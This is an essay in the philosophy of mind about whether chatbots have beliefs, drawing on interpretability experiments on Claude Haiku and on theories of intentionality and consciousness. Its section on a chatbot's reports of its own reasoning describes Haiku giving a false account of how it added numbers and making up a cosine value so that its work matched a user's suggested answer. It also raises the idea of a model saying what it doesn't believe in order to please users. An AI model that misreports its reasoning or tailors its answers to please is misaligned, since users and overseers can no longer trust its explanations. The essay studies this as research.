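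Most of these problems affect the graphs more than the replacements, which changed the real model and produced real answers. But for the replacements, the researchers forced groups of features to unusual levels (up to eight times their strength, in the table's last three rows), so the results are better evidence of what the network can do with a state for China than of what it normally does. The California result is the most convincing because it needed the least force. It shows that, at least for this sentence, Haiku has an inner state that carries content about Texas and combines with another state to produce the answer.

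### One state, many questions

If a belief is a state with a certain functional role, it has to play that role in many situations. An internal state representing Texas that appeared only when the model processed one sentence about Dallas wouldn't be much like a belief about Texas.

Earlier attempts to change a single stored fact had mixed results. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an older language model that continued "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", and the model stopped printing "Paris". Then they restored the original activations in one part of the network at a time to see which parts brought the answer back. Apart from the last layer before the output, a layer near the middle had the largest effect. After they adjusted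 the weights in that middle layer, the model's output placed the tower in Rome and included advice to fly to Rome to see it.

The advice about flights is the sort of consequence that a changed belief should have, but other tests showed that the change was patchy. The edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower". The method also treated "cheese" and the French word "fromage" separately, which suggested that it was finding facts about words. In the database program, by contrast, changing the record to `capital_of(Denver, United_States)` would change the answers to both "What is the capital of the United States?" and "What is Denver the capital of?" Even unedited language models can have trouble with the second kind of question. Goldstein and Levinstein cite research from 2024 on this "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to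 answer that B is A.

More recent evidence on wording is more favorable to the chatbot. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups that the three languages seemed to share, 20 were active in all three. The researchers then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English sentence, and Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each question. When they instead replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.

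The languages aren't completely interchangeable. Only 10 of the 27 features had enough influence to appear in the simplified graphs for all three, and English seems to be the default. But the languages overlapped more in Haiku than in a smaller model, so the separation of "cheese" from "fromage" is probably not a permanent limitation of language models. Capitals seem to work the same way as opposites, since one of the features in the Dallas study is active on phrases for "capital" in Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian.

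The clearest example of one state serving many purposes comes from arithmetic. Haiku has a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. It is active both in the sum 36 + 59 and when Haiku predicts the year in a citation. If the journal was founded in 1960, its 36th volume appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The original feature is also active in a table of astronomical measurements where the next time ends in 5. Block's machine would need a separate entry for each of these cases.

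None of these experiments changed a stored fact about a capital and then checked everything that should follow from it. Replacing Texas with California changes only activations, so it lasts for one answer. Chalmers compares activations to a judgment someone is making at the moment, and weights to a belief they still have while asleep. On this comparison, the Texas state in the Dallas study is something like part of a passing thought. The fact that Austin is the capital of Texas is stored in the weights, and it showed up only in the Texas state's effect on the answer.

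### Is there an inner mark for truth?

Researchers can also look inside a network by training a *probe*, a simple program that predicts something from the network's activations alone. In a 2023 experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein use as a case study, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The training data didn't include the board or the rules. A probe could still predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When the researchers changed the activations for a square, the model's next moves fit the changed board.

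In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes to read the rough locations of cities and landmarks from the internal states of a model trained only on text. So a chatbot's internal states for "Washington" may carry information about where the city is, as well as which words tend to appear near its name.

But a state can carry information about a subject without the chatbot taking anything to be true. A state for Washington could be active whether the chatbot stated or denied that Washington is the capital. Some researchers, including Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, argued in 2023 that activations also distinguish true sentences from false ones. If a chatbot marked some contents as true and its output depended on the mark, the marked contents would look much more like beliefs. But Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have argued that these studies are flawed, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave the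 question open.

One difficulty is that a truth probe must be trained on sentences that people have already sorted into true and false. Chalmers points out that this sorting is easy for an artificial world such as a board game but much harder in realistic cases. The true sentences also tend to share other features, such as being what most writers say. In the chatbot that learned only from text printed before 1800, a probe might mark "The capital of the United States is Philadelphia" as true in 1801, because that sentence resembles the true sentences on which the probe was trained.

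### What a chatbot says about its own reasoning

With people, we often find out what they believe and why by asking them. The same approach works badly with a chatbot.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. One group of features had estimated that the sum was near 92, while another had computed that it must end in 5. But when the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach. The researchers think Haiku learned to explain sums separately from learning to calculate them. It learned to explain them from texts in which people do so, but nobody had written down the method that its own network used.

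In a harder case, the user asked for a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423 and mentioned the answer they had worked out by hand. Haiku wrote out the steps, but it had worked backwards from the user's answer, making up a value for the cosine that led to it. When the user mentioned a different answer, Haiku's result changed to match. With an easier calculation, Haiku reached the correct answer even though the user had suggested a wrong one.

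A chatbot can answer correctly and still give a false account of its reasoning, and the steps it writes out before an answer can be made up to fit that answer. This doesn't show that the chatbot has no beliefs about numbers or capitals, since a person who adds correctly might also describe the method wrongly. But a chatbot's statement "I know this because I learned it from an atlas" is very weak evidence about how it got "Washington", so researchers have to use experiments inside the network to find out what they could learn from a person by asking.

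### When a true answer is a guess

Sometimes a model produces an answer without a stored fact behind it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", using a name unfamiliar to the model. Haiku continued with "Pickleball", which is a sensible continuation because the next words are likely to name a sport. When a user asked the same thing as a question, Haiku responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no record of such a person.

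The researchers found that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default in conversations with a user. Other features suppress this group when the name is familiar, as they did for a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan. By switching on the features for a familiar name or a known answer, the researchers could make Haiku name apparently random sports for Batkin, including chess. They had to use strong interventions, and some of their predictions failed, so they think they found only part of the mechanism.

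The mechanism can also go wrong without any intervention. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because Haiku recognised his name. Suppressing them made Haiku decline to answer. Whether it answered evidently depended on its familiarity with the person rather than on whether it had the fact the user wanted.

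Suppose a user asks for the capital of Palau, and a chatbot that has picked up only the names of a few places there guesses "Ngerulmud", which is correct. The answer refers to the right place, is about it and is true, so it meets premise (1) as well as the sentence about Washington does. But the chatbot no more believes it than a quiz contestant who presses a button at random believes the answer that lights up. So even if chatbots can have beliefs, a single true answer can't show that the chatbot believes it.

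Cappelen and Dever could accept this, because they infer knowledge from reliably correct answers to many questions, which guessing would rarely produce. The answer about Washington is also very unlikely to be a guess, because chatbots give it in many wordings and languages, and it fits their other answers about the city. But this evidence is about a pattern of answers and what produces it, and none of it is visible in the one sentence on the screen.

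### Goldstein and Levinstein on representation and action

Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether language models represent the world and whether they have beliefs. They draw five conditions for representation from different philosophical theories. A state should carry information about the world, help to cause what the system does, take part in familiar patterns of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and result from a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five.

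In one of their examples of structure, a language model can represent words as lists of numbers, with the difference between the lists for "Paris" and "France" similar to the difference between those for "Tokyo" and "Japan". They admit that structure alone can't determine what a state is about, since different subjects can have the same structure, as with the records that could be about capitals or football.

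Much of the evidence comes from different networks, which is a problem for their case. The Othello model had learned only Othello, another small network did only one kind of addition, and the experiments on the structure of colours used GPT-3. If one network meets the condition about information and another meets the condition about reasoning, it doesn't follow that any network has a state that meets both. The Texas state in Haiku is better evidence, because a single group of features seems to meet several conditions. It is active when a text concerns Texas, affects the answer, and forms the middle step of an inference that a person might make. The state for California can also take its place in that inference.

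The Texas state meets the condition about selection if training kept it because it tracks Texas, rather than only because it helps to predict words. Deciding between these explanations raises the symbol grounding problem again. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world may be a good way to predict words. The Dallas study is consistent with this answer but doesn't prove it.

They are much less confident about beliefs. They say that on nearly every theory, a belief also involves stable dispositions to act, and a chatbot acts mostly by producing text. They don't think this is a serious obstacle in itself, because a person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires. They cite a study of the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. A version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3 made more generous proposals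 after playing the other role. Programs that write software provide stronger evidence, because they break a task into parts, run tests, and change their plans when a test fails.

But the user sets the goals of such programs, and the authors describe each session as starting from nothing. (Lin points out that some products store information between conversations, outside the model's weights.) The authors also worry that training produces a patchwork of tendencies instead of one set of goals. They see instability as potentially the most serious threat, since a slightly different question can lead to very different behaviour.

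They suggest two possible replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The chatbot that has just heard that the government moved to Denver and the copy that still answers "Washington" would then be two different believers. Or perhaps the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe in order to achieve it. This reply assumes that what the model represents can differ from what it says. The cosine example shows that a user's expectations can shape an answer, but not that the model represented the right answer and hid it.

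Instability also affects some answers less than others. A chatbot whose views on a difficult moral question change with the wording may still name the same capital every time.

Another objection draws on the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that a state is a belief only if its owner can revise it in response to strong evidence against it. The chatbot's weights don't change when a user tells it about the move to Denver. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the chatbot can still use the news during the conversation, so its current judgments can respond to evidence even if its weights can't. If Helton is right, though, this reply has the odd implication that the chatbot could believe Washington is the capital while answering the question, but what its weights store between conversations would not be a belief.

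### Chalmers on reading attitudes off the machine

Chalmers wants to find complete thoughts inside a network, not just concepts such as "Texas". If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the network might be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. He also wants to find the attitude that the system takes to each thought, which it could hold as a goal, a belief or just a supposition. He calls this *propositional interpretability*.

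His proposed test is a *thought log*, a running list of a system's most important attitudes. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, a judgment with 0.8 confidence that a certain move will win, and then the goal of making that move. The log for the chatbot in the example might record the goal of answering the user and the judgment that Washington is the capital.

The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and trying to work out from them what Karl believes, wants and means. We never know that much about a person's brain, but we can know almost everything about a network's weights and activations. If reference depends on history, we would also need facts about the network's surroundings.

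Chalmers thinks current methods fall well short of a thought log. Editing facts and training probes both require researchers to decide in advance which thought to look for. Methods like the one in the Dallas study, which break activations down into features, can turn up things nobody was looking for, but they mostly find concepts. Chalmers sees promise in work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024), who found traces of which concepts belong together. From a model's activations, they could tell that it had read that Greg lives in Italy, and not just that it had read about Greg and about Italy. They did this for a few fixed kinds of fact in a small artificial world.

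The 98 percent for "Austin" is the probability that "Austin" is the next word. Unlike the chess log, it doesn't directly give the model's confidence in its answer. A chatbot could be certain about the capital and still be uncertain about how to continue the Dallas sentence, because other possible continuations included "the" and "not", and "the" could begin a true statement about Austin.

Chalmers answers the objection that computers have no minds and therefore no attitudes by saying that researchers can look for *generalised* attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal, whether or not it believes anything. Looking for generalised attitudes is sensible if the aim is to predict what a machine will do, but it doesn't tell us whether the chatbot is in an intentional state like a person's belief. He thinks several notions are close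 to our word "belief", and that disputes about which of them is the real one will be at least partly about words. He also doesn't think mistakes rule out beliefs. A system that always gives the same wrong answer seems to have a false belief, and one whose answer changes with the wording seems to be making different judgments at different times.

Part of the question is empirical, however. The experiments give good evidence that a language model can have inner states with content and can combine them to reach an answer, but they don't show what attitude, if any, the model takes to that content. Suppose a user asks the chatbot for a story in which Denver is the capital of the United States, and later asks where to send a real petition to Congress. Inner states for Denver and for being a capital would presumably be active during the story, and the chatbot would presumably still answer "Washington"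 to the question about the petition. If researchers could find what in the network keeps the story's capital separate from the real one, and could make the chatbot rely on the story's capital by changing it, they would have found something that performs part of the function of belief. The Dallas study changed only the content of the model's states, so changing the attitude would take this other kind of experiment.

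## Does an intentional state require consciousness?

Even if researchers found the part of a chatbot's network that keeps a story's capital separate from the real one, some philosophers would deny that the researchers had found a belief. They think that nothing a state does can make it about Washington unless consciousness is part of the explanation.

They mean phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like, for the subject, to be in it, as there is something it is like to taste coffee. On the *phenomenal intentionality theory*, this is where original intentionality comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes three versions:

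- On the weak version, some intentional states consist in experiences. For example, someone who has the experience of seeing a red cube represents a red cube just by having it.
- On the moderate version, every intentional state either consists in experiences or gets its content at least partly from states that do.
- On the strong version, every intentional state consists in experiences.

The philosophers David Pitt and Angela Mendelovici defend the strong version, which Kriegel (2013) also attributes to Brentano. On this version, a computer without consciousness has no intentional states. Searle, Terence Horgan, John Tienson, Adam Pautz and Kriegel himself hold versions of the moderate view, on which such a computer could have only intentional states whose content depends on somebody's experience. The weak version allows intentional states that have nothing to do with consciousness, so it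 doesn't rule them out for the computer.

These claims cover only the intentional states that actually exist, not all possible ones. But chatbots exist, and if one had an intentional state that did not depend on anyone's experience, the moderate version would be false. So nobody can establish the moderate version by studying only human minds and then use it to rule out intentional states in chatbots. Its defenders need an argument about what makes any state be about something.

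### What it is like to think of a capital

Horgan and Tienson (2002) oppose what they call *separatism*, the view that consciousness and intentionality are independent of each other. Separatists typically say that pains and itches are feelings that aren't about anything, and that having a belief about something doesn't feel like anything.

Horgan and Tienson ask readers to pay attention to their own thoughts. "Time flies" can be a remark about how quickly time passes or an order to someone with a stopwatch at an insect race. The words sound the same, but the experience of hearing them differs with the meaning. They also claim that thinking that rabbits have tails feels different from wondering whether they do. If so, what it is like to be in a state could settle the attitude, such as thinking or wondering, as well as the content. The experiments on language models haven't settled the attitude.

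Horgan and Tienson imagine a creature whose experiences are exactly like yours throughout its life, although it might be a brain in a vat. When you see a picture hanging crooked, the creature has the same experience, which is accurate only if there is a crooked picture in front of the creature. The experience therefore has content whatever the creature's surroundings. They conclude that theories like Dretske's and Millikan's, which base all content on links to the outside world, are deeply mistaken.

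Pautz's *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?* explains that Horgan and Tienson think relations to the environment determine the reference of some thoughts, such as thoughts about Washington. If a teacher had a duplicate on a distant planet with its own Washington, the duplicate's thoughts would be about that city. So consciousness alone wouldn't connect a computer to our Washington either.

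Some critics, going by introspection, say that the two ways of hearing "Time flies" differ only in the images and feelings that come with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Robert Wilson's account of an experiment on himself. He thought to himself that George Bush was President and noticed sights and sounds from a televised speech. After a short break, he had the same thought again and noticed nothing distinctly Bush-like.

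A defender can reply that different experiences may have the same content, as when a person thinks of the capital with or without picturing the Capitol dome. The defender will find it harder to explain how an experience with nothing distinctive about it could have one particular content. Bailey and Richards (2013) argue in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality* that Horgan and Tienson haven't shown that experience determines even the beliefs we form through perception.

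### Searle's connection principle

Searle has another argument, which doesn't depend on whether thoughts have a distinctive feel. It is also separate from the Chinese room argument and would apply to a machine that was much more than its program. It starts from the fact that we always think of a thing in some particular way. A person can think of Washington as the capital without thinking of it as the city on the Potomac, just as a man can want water without wanting H₂O. Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, calls this the *aspectual shape* of a state. In outline, he argues as follows:

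1. Every intentional state presents its object under some aspects and not others.
2. Facts about behaviour and neurons, described as such, don't amount to facts about aspects.
3. While a state is unconscious, nothing exists of it except facts about neurons.
4. Some unconscious states, such as a sleeping person's beliefs, are nevertheless genuine intentional states and so have aspects.
5. An unconscious state can have an aspect only by being able to cause conscious thoughts with that aspect.

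He concludes that every intentional state is either conscious or potentially conscious, and he calls this the *connection principle*.

Most philosophers would accept that beliefs have aspects, but it isn't clear that aspects have to involve consciousness. A girl might learn in class which city is the capital and also canoe past a large city on the Potomac, without realising that they are the same city. The database program could similarly have one symbol for the capital and another for the city on the Potomac, with no record that they stand for the same place. Like the girl, it could answer other questions about the capital but not whether the capital is on the Potomac. This looks like a difference in aspect without any consciousness.

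Searle would object that an aspect must matter to the agent, and nothing about the city matters to the database program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Van Gulick replied that Searle's notion of an aspect covertly includes consciousness, and that Searle's argument fails with a more neutral notion. If "matter to the agent" means "matter consciously", Searle has assumed what he set out to prove.

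To support his claim about behaviour, Searle imagines a man who says yes when asked whether he wants water and no when asked whether he wants H₂O. The man's answers don't settle the aspect under which he wants the water, because we would also have to know what he means by the two words. Searle says that a perfect science of the brain wouldn't settle it directly either. We might infer from the man's neurons that he wanted water, but a description of neurons isn't itself a description of a desire.

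Searle is right that a description of neurons doesn't describe a thought's aspect, the particular way the thought represents its object. But the neurons could still give the thought its aspect, just as the coloured dots in a printed photograph make up a face even though a list of the dots doesn't describe one. Searle also holds that conscious thoughts are processes in the brain, so he accepts that some brain processes have aspects. He still has to explain why an unconscious process couldn't have one.

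An externalist would challenge the claim that an unconscious state is nothing but neurons. The girl got one of her ideas of Washington from a lesson and the other from a canoe trip, and this remains true while she is asleep, so her history might separate the two aspects. That would take her whole history, though, not just the city her ideas come from. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who had two names for Venus and thought the names referred to different stars. Both names originated with the same planet, so their origin alone can't explain why the Greeks thought of it in two ways.

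Even if all of Searle's other claims are true, something other than potential consciousness might give unconscious states their aspects. In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore complain that he chose potential consciousness only because he couldn't think of anything else. They say he has given us no more reason to choose it than to choose the relative humidity.

### Which of several contents?

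Searle also argues that a creature that was never conscious couldn't have intentional states. He draws on an example that W. V. O. Quine published in 1960. Suppose people who speak an unfamiliar language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part", since wherever there is one there is the other. Quine thought nothing in the speakers' behaviour settles which it means.

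Kripke gave an arithmetical example in 1982. He defined an operation called *quus*, which we can write as ⊕:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, all her answers are correct for both plus and quus. More practice wouldn't remove the problem, because some numbers are too large for anyone to add, and we could define a version of quus that differs from plus only for those.

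We can do the same to the stored record. Let a country's *quapital* be its capital until the year 2100 and its largest city after that. The record `capital_of(Washington_DC, United_States)` is true today whether `capital_of` means capital or quapital. The program's rule that a capital lies in its country also works for quapitals. And `Washington_DC` could stand for the city or for its undetached parts. Connecting the program to Washington would rule out reading its records as being about football, but not as being about the city's parts, because anything connected to the city is also connected to its parts. The programmer presumably meant the capital, but if the programmer's intention settles what the record means, the record's content is borrowed from the programmer.

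Horgan, Tienson and George Graham think that only consciousness can solve this problem. Pautz reconstructs their argument from three premises:

1. There are generally definite facts about what we believe and mean.
2. Physical facts can't fix them.
3. If physical facts can't fix them, only the experience of thinking can.

Some philosophers conclude that the experience of thinking fixes what we believe and mean. On their view, thinking of a rabbit is a different experience from thinking of a collection of undetached rabbit parts, and the database program has no such experiences to settle what its record is about.

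Pautz objects to the second and third premises. Many philosophers have offered physical solutions to Quine's and Kripke's problems, and Horgan, Graham and Tienson neither refute them one by one nor give a general reason why they must all fail. Pautz argues that the third premise leaves out the possibility that *sensory* experience, together with the functional roles of our states, determines what we think. He prefers this view, and he doubts that there is any further experience of thinking that could determine content. He adds that defenders of the argument say very little about how such an experience would do this. Galen Strawson, for example, asks how it could make content definite and answers, "It just can."

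The argument also creates a problem for anyone who thinks consciousness is physical. If physical facts determine what we experience, and experience determines what we think, then physical facts determine what we think, and the second premise is false. To keep the second premise, one must deny that physical facts determine every fact about consciousness. Graham, Horgan and Tienson acknowledge that their position might amount to dualism, the view that the mind isn't wholly physical.

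Dennett would reject the first premise, since he thinks that what people believe can be indeterminate. Searle infers that if there is no fact about which aspect a state has, it has no aspect and therefore no intentionality. But a state could be indefinite between a few contents and still exclude most others. A child who isn't sure whether a capital is where the government sits or where the king lives still has a belief about Washington and not about rabbits. So even if nothing settles whether the record is about capitals or quapitals, the record could still be about something.

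### A robot with a translator

*Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem* (Anderson, 2012) describes an unconscious robot for which it isn't clear where the thinker ends. In the example, John builds Robby to find a medicinal compound, C1, on a distant planet. When the market for C1 collapses, he moves Robby to a second planet, where by luck the same sensors respond to a valuable solvent, C2. Robby keeps reporting "C1", so John installs a cheap translator in front of Robby's voice-box that changes "C1" to "C2", and another behind Robby's microphones that changes "C2" to "C1".

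Robby seems to want C2 if the translators are parts of him, but if they are separate devices, he still wants C1 and John is mistranslating him. Anderson finds no principled way to decide whether they are parts of him, and calls this the *composition problem*. The football league could create the same problem by adding a filter to the database program that changes "Washington" to "Ana" and "capital" to "captain".

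The problem seems to go away when the victim is a person. Anderson imagines kidnapping his neighbour Sally and taking her to a planet where her senses mislead her. She thinks she is growing flowers but is actually mining C2. Putting translators in her brain wouldn't give her a desire for C2. Anderson argues that a thing can have genuine beliefs only if it matters morally in its own right, as a dog does. If mattering morally depends on being able to feel pleasure and pain, an unconscious robot can't have genuine beliefs.

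But Sally also differs from the filter's effect on the program's output because she learned about flowers on Earth long before the kidnapping. A theory that bases content on history can therefore also explain why she is still thinking about flowers. On the same theory, Robby was looking for C1, at least when he arrived on the second planet, because John built him for that. The comparison therefore counts against theories based only on present behaviour, but it doesn't show that consciousness is necessary.

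### The sleeping believer

People aren't conscious of most of their beliefs most of the time. Searle gives the example of a man in a dreamless sleep who believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado. The man isn't experiencing anything, so if intentional states require experience, he seems to stop believing this when he falls asleep and start again when he wakes.

Searle replies that the sleeper's belief about Washington is real, but consists in the brain's capacity to cause conscious thoughts. He compares it to bleach, which is still bleach in a closed bottle because it can whiten things. But the comparison suggests a difficulty. Bleach can make a shirt white without being white, and a state of the sleeper's brain could similarly cause a thought about Washington without itself being about Washington.

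A disposition to have the right conscious thoughts isn't always enough for belief either. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke discusses a man who consciously judges that the sexes are equal but regularly acts as though they aren't. We would naturally say that he has sexist beliefs, whatever he consciously thinks.

Searle's reply would exclude a computer that could never be conscious. The database program's record tends to cause conscious thoughts that Washington is the capital, but only in users, as an almanac does, and Searle requires the thoughts to belong to whoever has the belief. However, he also counts a capacity for conscious thought that is blocked, for example by a brain injury. He even considers people whose brains are in exactly the state that normally goes with wanting water, but who are built so that they can never become aware of wanting it. He says their capacity is blocked,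 not missing. If engineers could make a chatbot conscious by adding one component, it would be hard to say whether its capacity had been blocked before or it had lacked the capacity altogether.

Fodor and Lepore argue that Searle's requirement that an intentional state be "potentially conscious" is either too weak or too strong. It is too weak if it means only that an unconscious state could conceivably be conscious, which nobody needs to deny. They imagine a pill that would let us observe our own unconscious processing of grammar, and point out that linguists could accept the possibility of such a pill without changing their theories. To rule anything out, Searle has to claim that the same state could have been conscious. But becoming conscious changes what a state does, and what it does helps to determine what kind of state it is. In their analogy, a whisper and a shout can both convey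 that the British are coming, but a particular whisper probably couldn't have been a shout. Some unconscious states might likewise be unable to become conscious without being replaced by different ones.

Other defenders of the moderate version say that the sleeper's belief has derived content. On one account, the belief gets its content from its connections with the sleeper's own experiences, such as his conscious thoughts about Washington when he is awake, and not from other people's use of it, as a road sign does. This account counts the sleeper's belief as an intentional state but excludes an unconscious computer's record, because the computer has no experiences to which the record could be connected.

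Kriegel's account is more permissive. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an unconscious state has a content if an ideal interpreter would be disposed to ascribe that content to it. The interpreter is perfectly rational and knows every fact about the world except those about derived content. This interpreter would know that the sleeper will wake up and address his petition to Washington, and would presumably credit him with the belief. But the interpreter would also know how a chatbot combines the state for Texas with the concept of a capital, and how it answers thousands of questions about Washington, and might well ascribe content to the chatbot's states too. One could exclude those states by adding that the interpreter ascribes content only to conscious subjects, but this restriction would need an independent reason.

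Strawson, Pitt and Mendelovici accept the consequence that the others try to avoid, that the sleeper is not in an intentional state at all. Strawson writes that "[t]o have a belief is not to be in any contentful mental state" but to be disposed to be in one. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the disagreement with Searle may be partly about words, since both sides think the sleeper has a certain disposition and differ over whether to call it intentional.

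Denying that unconscious beliefs are intentional states would change the question about the computer. A geography teacher who is thinking about lunch still believes that Washington is the capital, but on this view she isn't in an intentional state about it. So showing that the computer isn't in an intentional state wouldn't show that it differs from a typical believer. The teacher would differ from the computer because she can consciously think that Washington is the capital whenever someone asks her.

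Functionalists can explain the sleeper's belief more easily, because they can say he is still in a state that will combine with his other beliefs and desires when he wakes up. But the record in a switched-off computer will also have its usual effects when somebody turns the computer on. If this readiness is enough for the sleeper to have a belief, then a computer's lack of consciousness is no reason to deny that it has beliefs, although its record might fail to be a belief for other reasons.

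### Content without consciousness

*Consciousness and Intentionality* (Mendelovici and Bourget, 2022) reports that philosophers in recent decades have widely assumed that consciousness and intentionality are independent. Many of the arguments about chatbots follow this approach. Goldstein and Levinstein ask what a chatbot represents and how it is disposed to act, and Powers thinks a computer could have intentional states without being conscious. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) calls people "inflationists" if they think at least some everyday psychological descriptions of language models are justified. Someone who considers consciousness and intentionality independent can be an inflationist about a chatbot's beliefs without thinking that it feels anything.

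Separatists can point to the unconscious states that psychologists and linguists already use in their explanations. When someone hears "Visiting relatives can be boring", her brain works out the grammar without her noticing. Many researchers say her brain represents the structure of the sentence. Mendelovici and others reply that such states don't really represent anything, though it is useful to treat them as if they did. The explanations work equally well whether or not states that could never become conscious count as mental, and Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, doubts that many cognitive scientists care about the question.

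Success in explaining unconscious human processing doesn't show that a chatbot could have beliefs without ever being conscious. Fodor and Lepore note that all the unconscious states cognitive scientists study belong to creatures that are conscious at least some of the time. Although they reject Searle's argument, they find it plausible that something with no conscious states couldn't have intentional ones.

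The two sides disagree most clearly about what would follow if one of the three programs turned out to be conscious:

| Program | If original intentionality comes from consciousness | If content and consciousness are separable |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup program, not conscious | No original intentionality | No belief, because the row does almost nothing |
| Database program, not conscious | No original intentionality | At most a very limited belief |
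| Chatbot, not conscious | No original intentionality | Possibly a belief, depending on what its states represent and do |
| Lookup program, conscious | Depends on what it experiences | Still no belief about Washington |
| Chatbot, conscious | Depends on what it experiences | No more of a belief about Washington than before |

Suppose the lookup program sees a flash of red each time someone presses Enter. Horgan and Tienson think that even simple sensations have content, so on their view the program would be in an intentional state and conclusion (4) would be true. But the state would be about something red and unrelated to the printed sentence. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, similarly argues that consciousness alone wouldn't give a language model's words a meaning of their own.

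Defenders of phenomenal intentionality would disagree about whether a conscious chatbot without sensations could have definite thoughts. Suppose there was something it was like for such a chatbot to think that Washington is the capital. Horgan and Tienson could say that this experience gave its thought a content, although the reference to Washington would still depend on the chatbot's connection with the city. Pautz thinks that all definite content comes from sensory experience, so on his view the chatbot would have no definite thoughts about anything.
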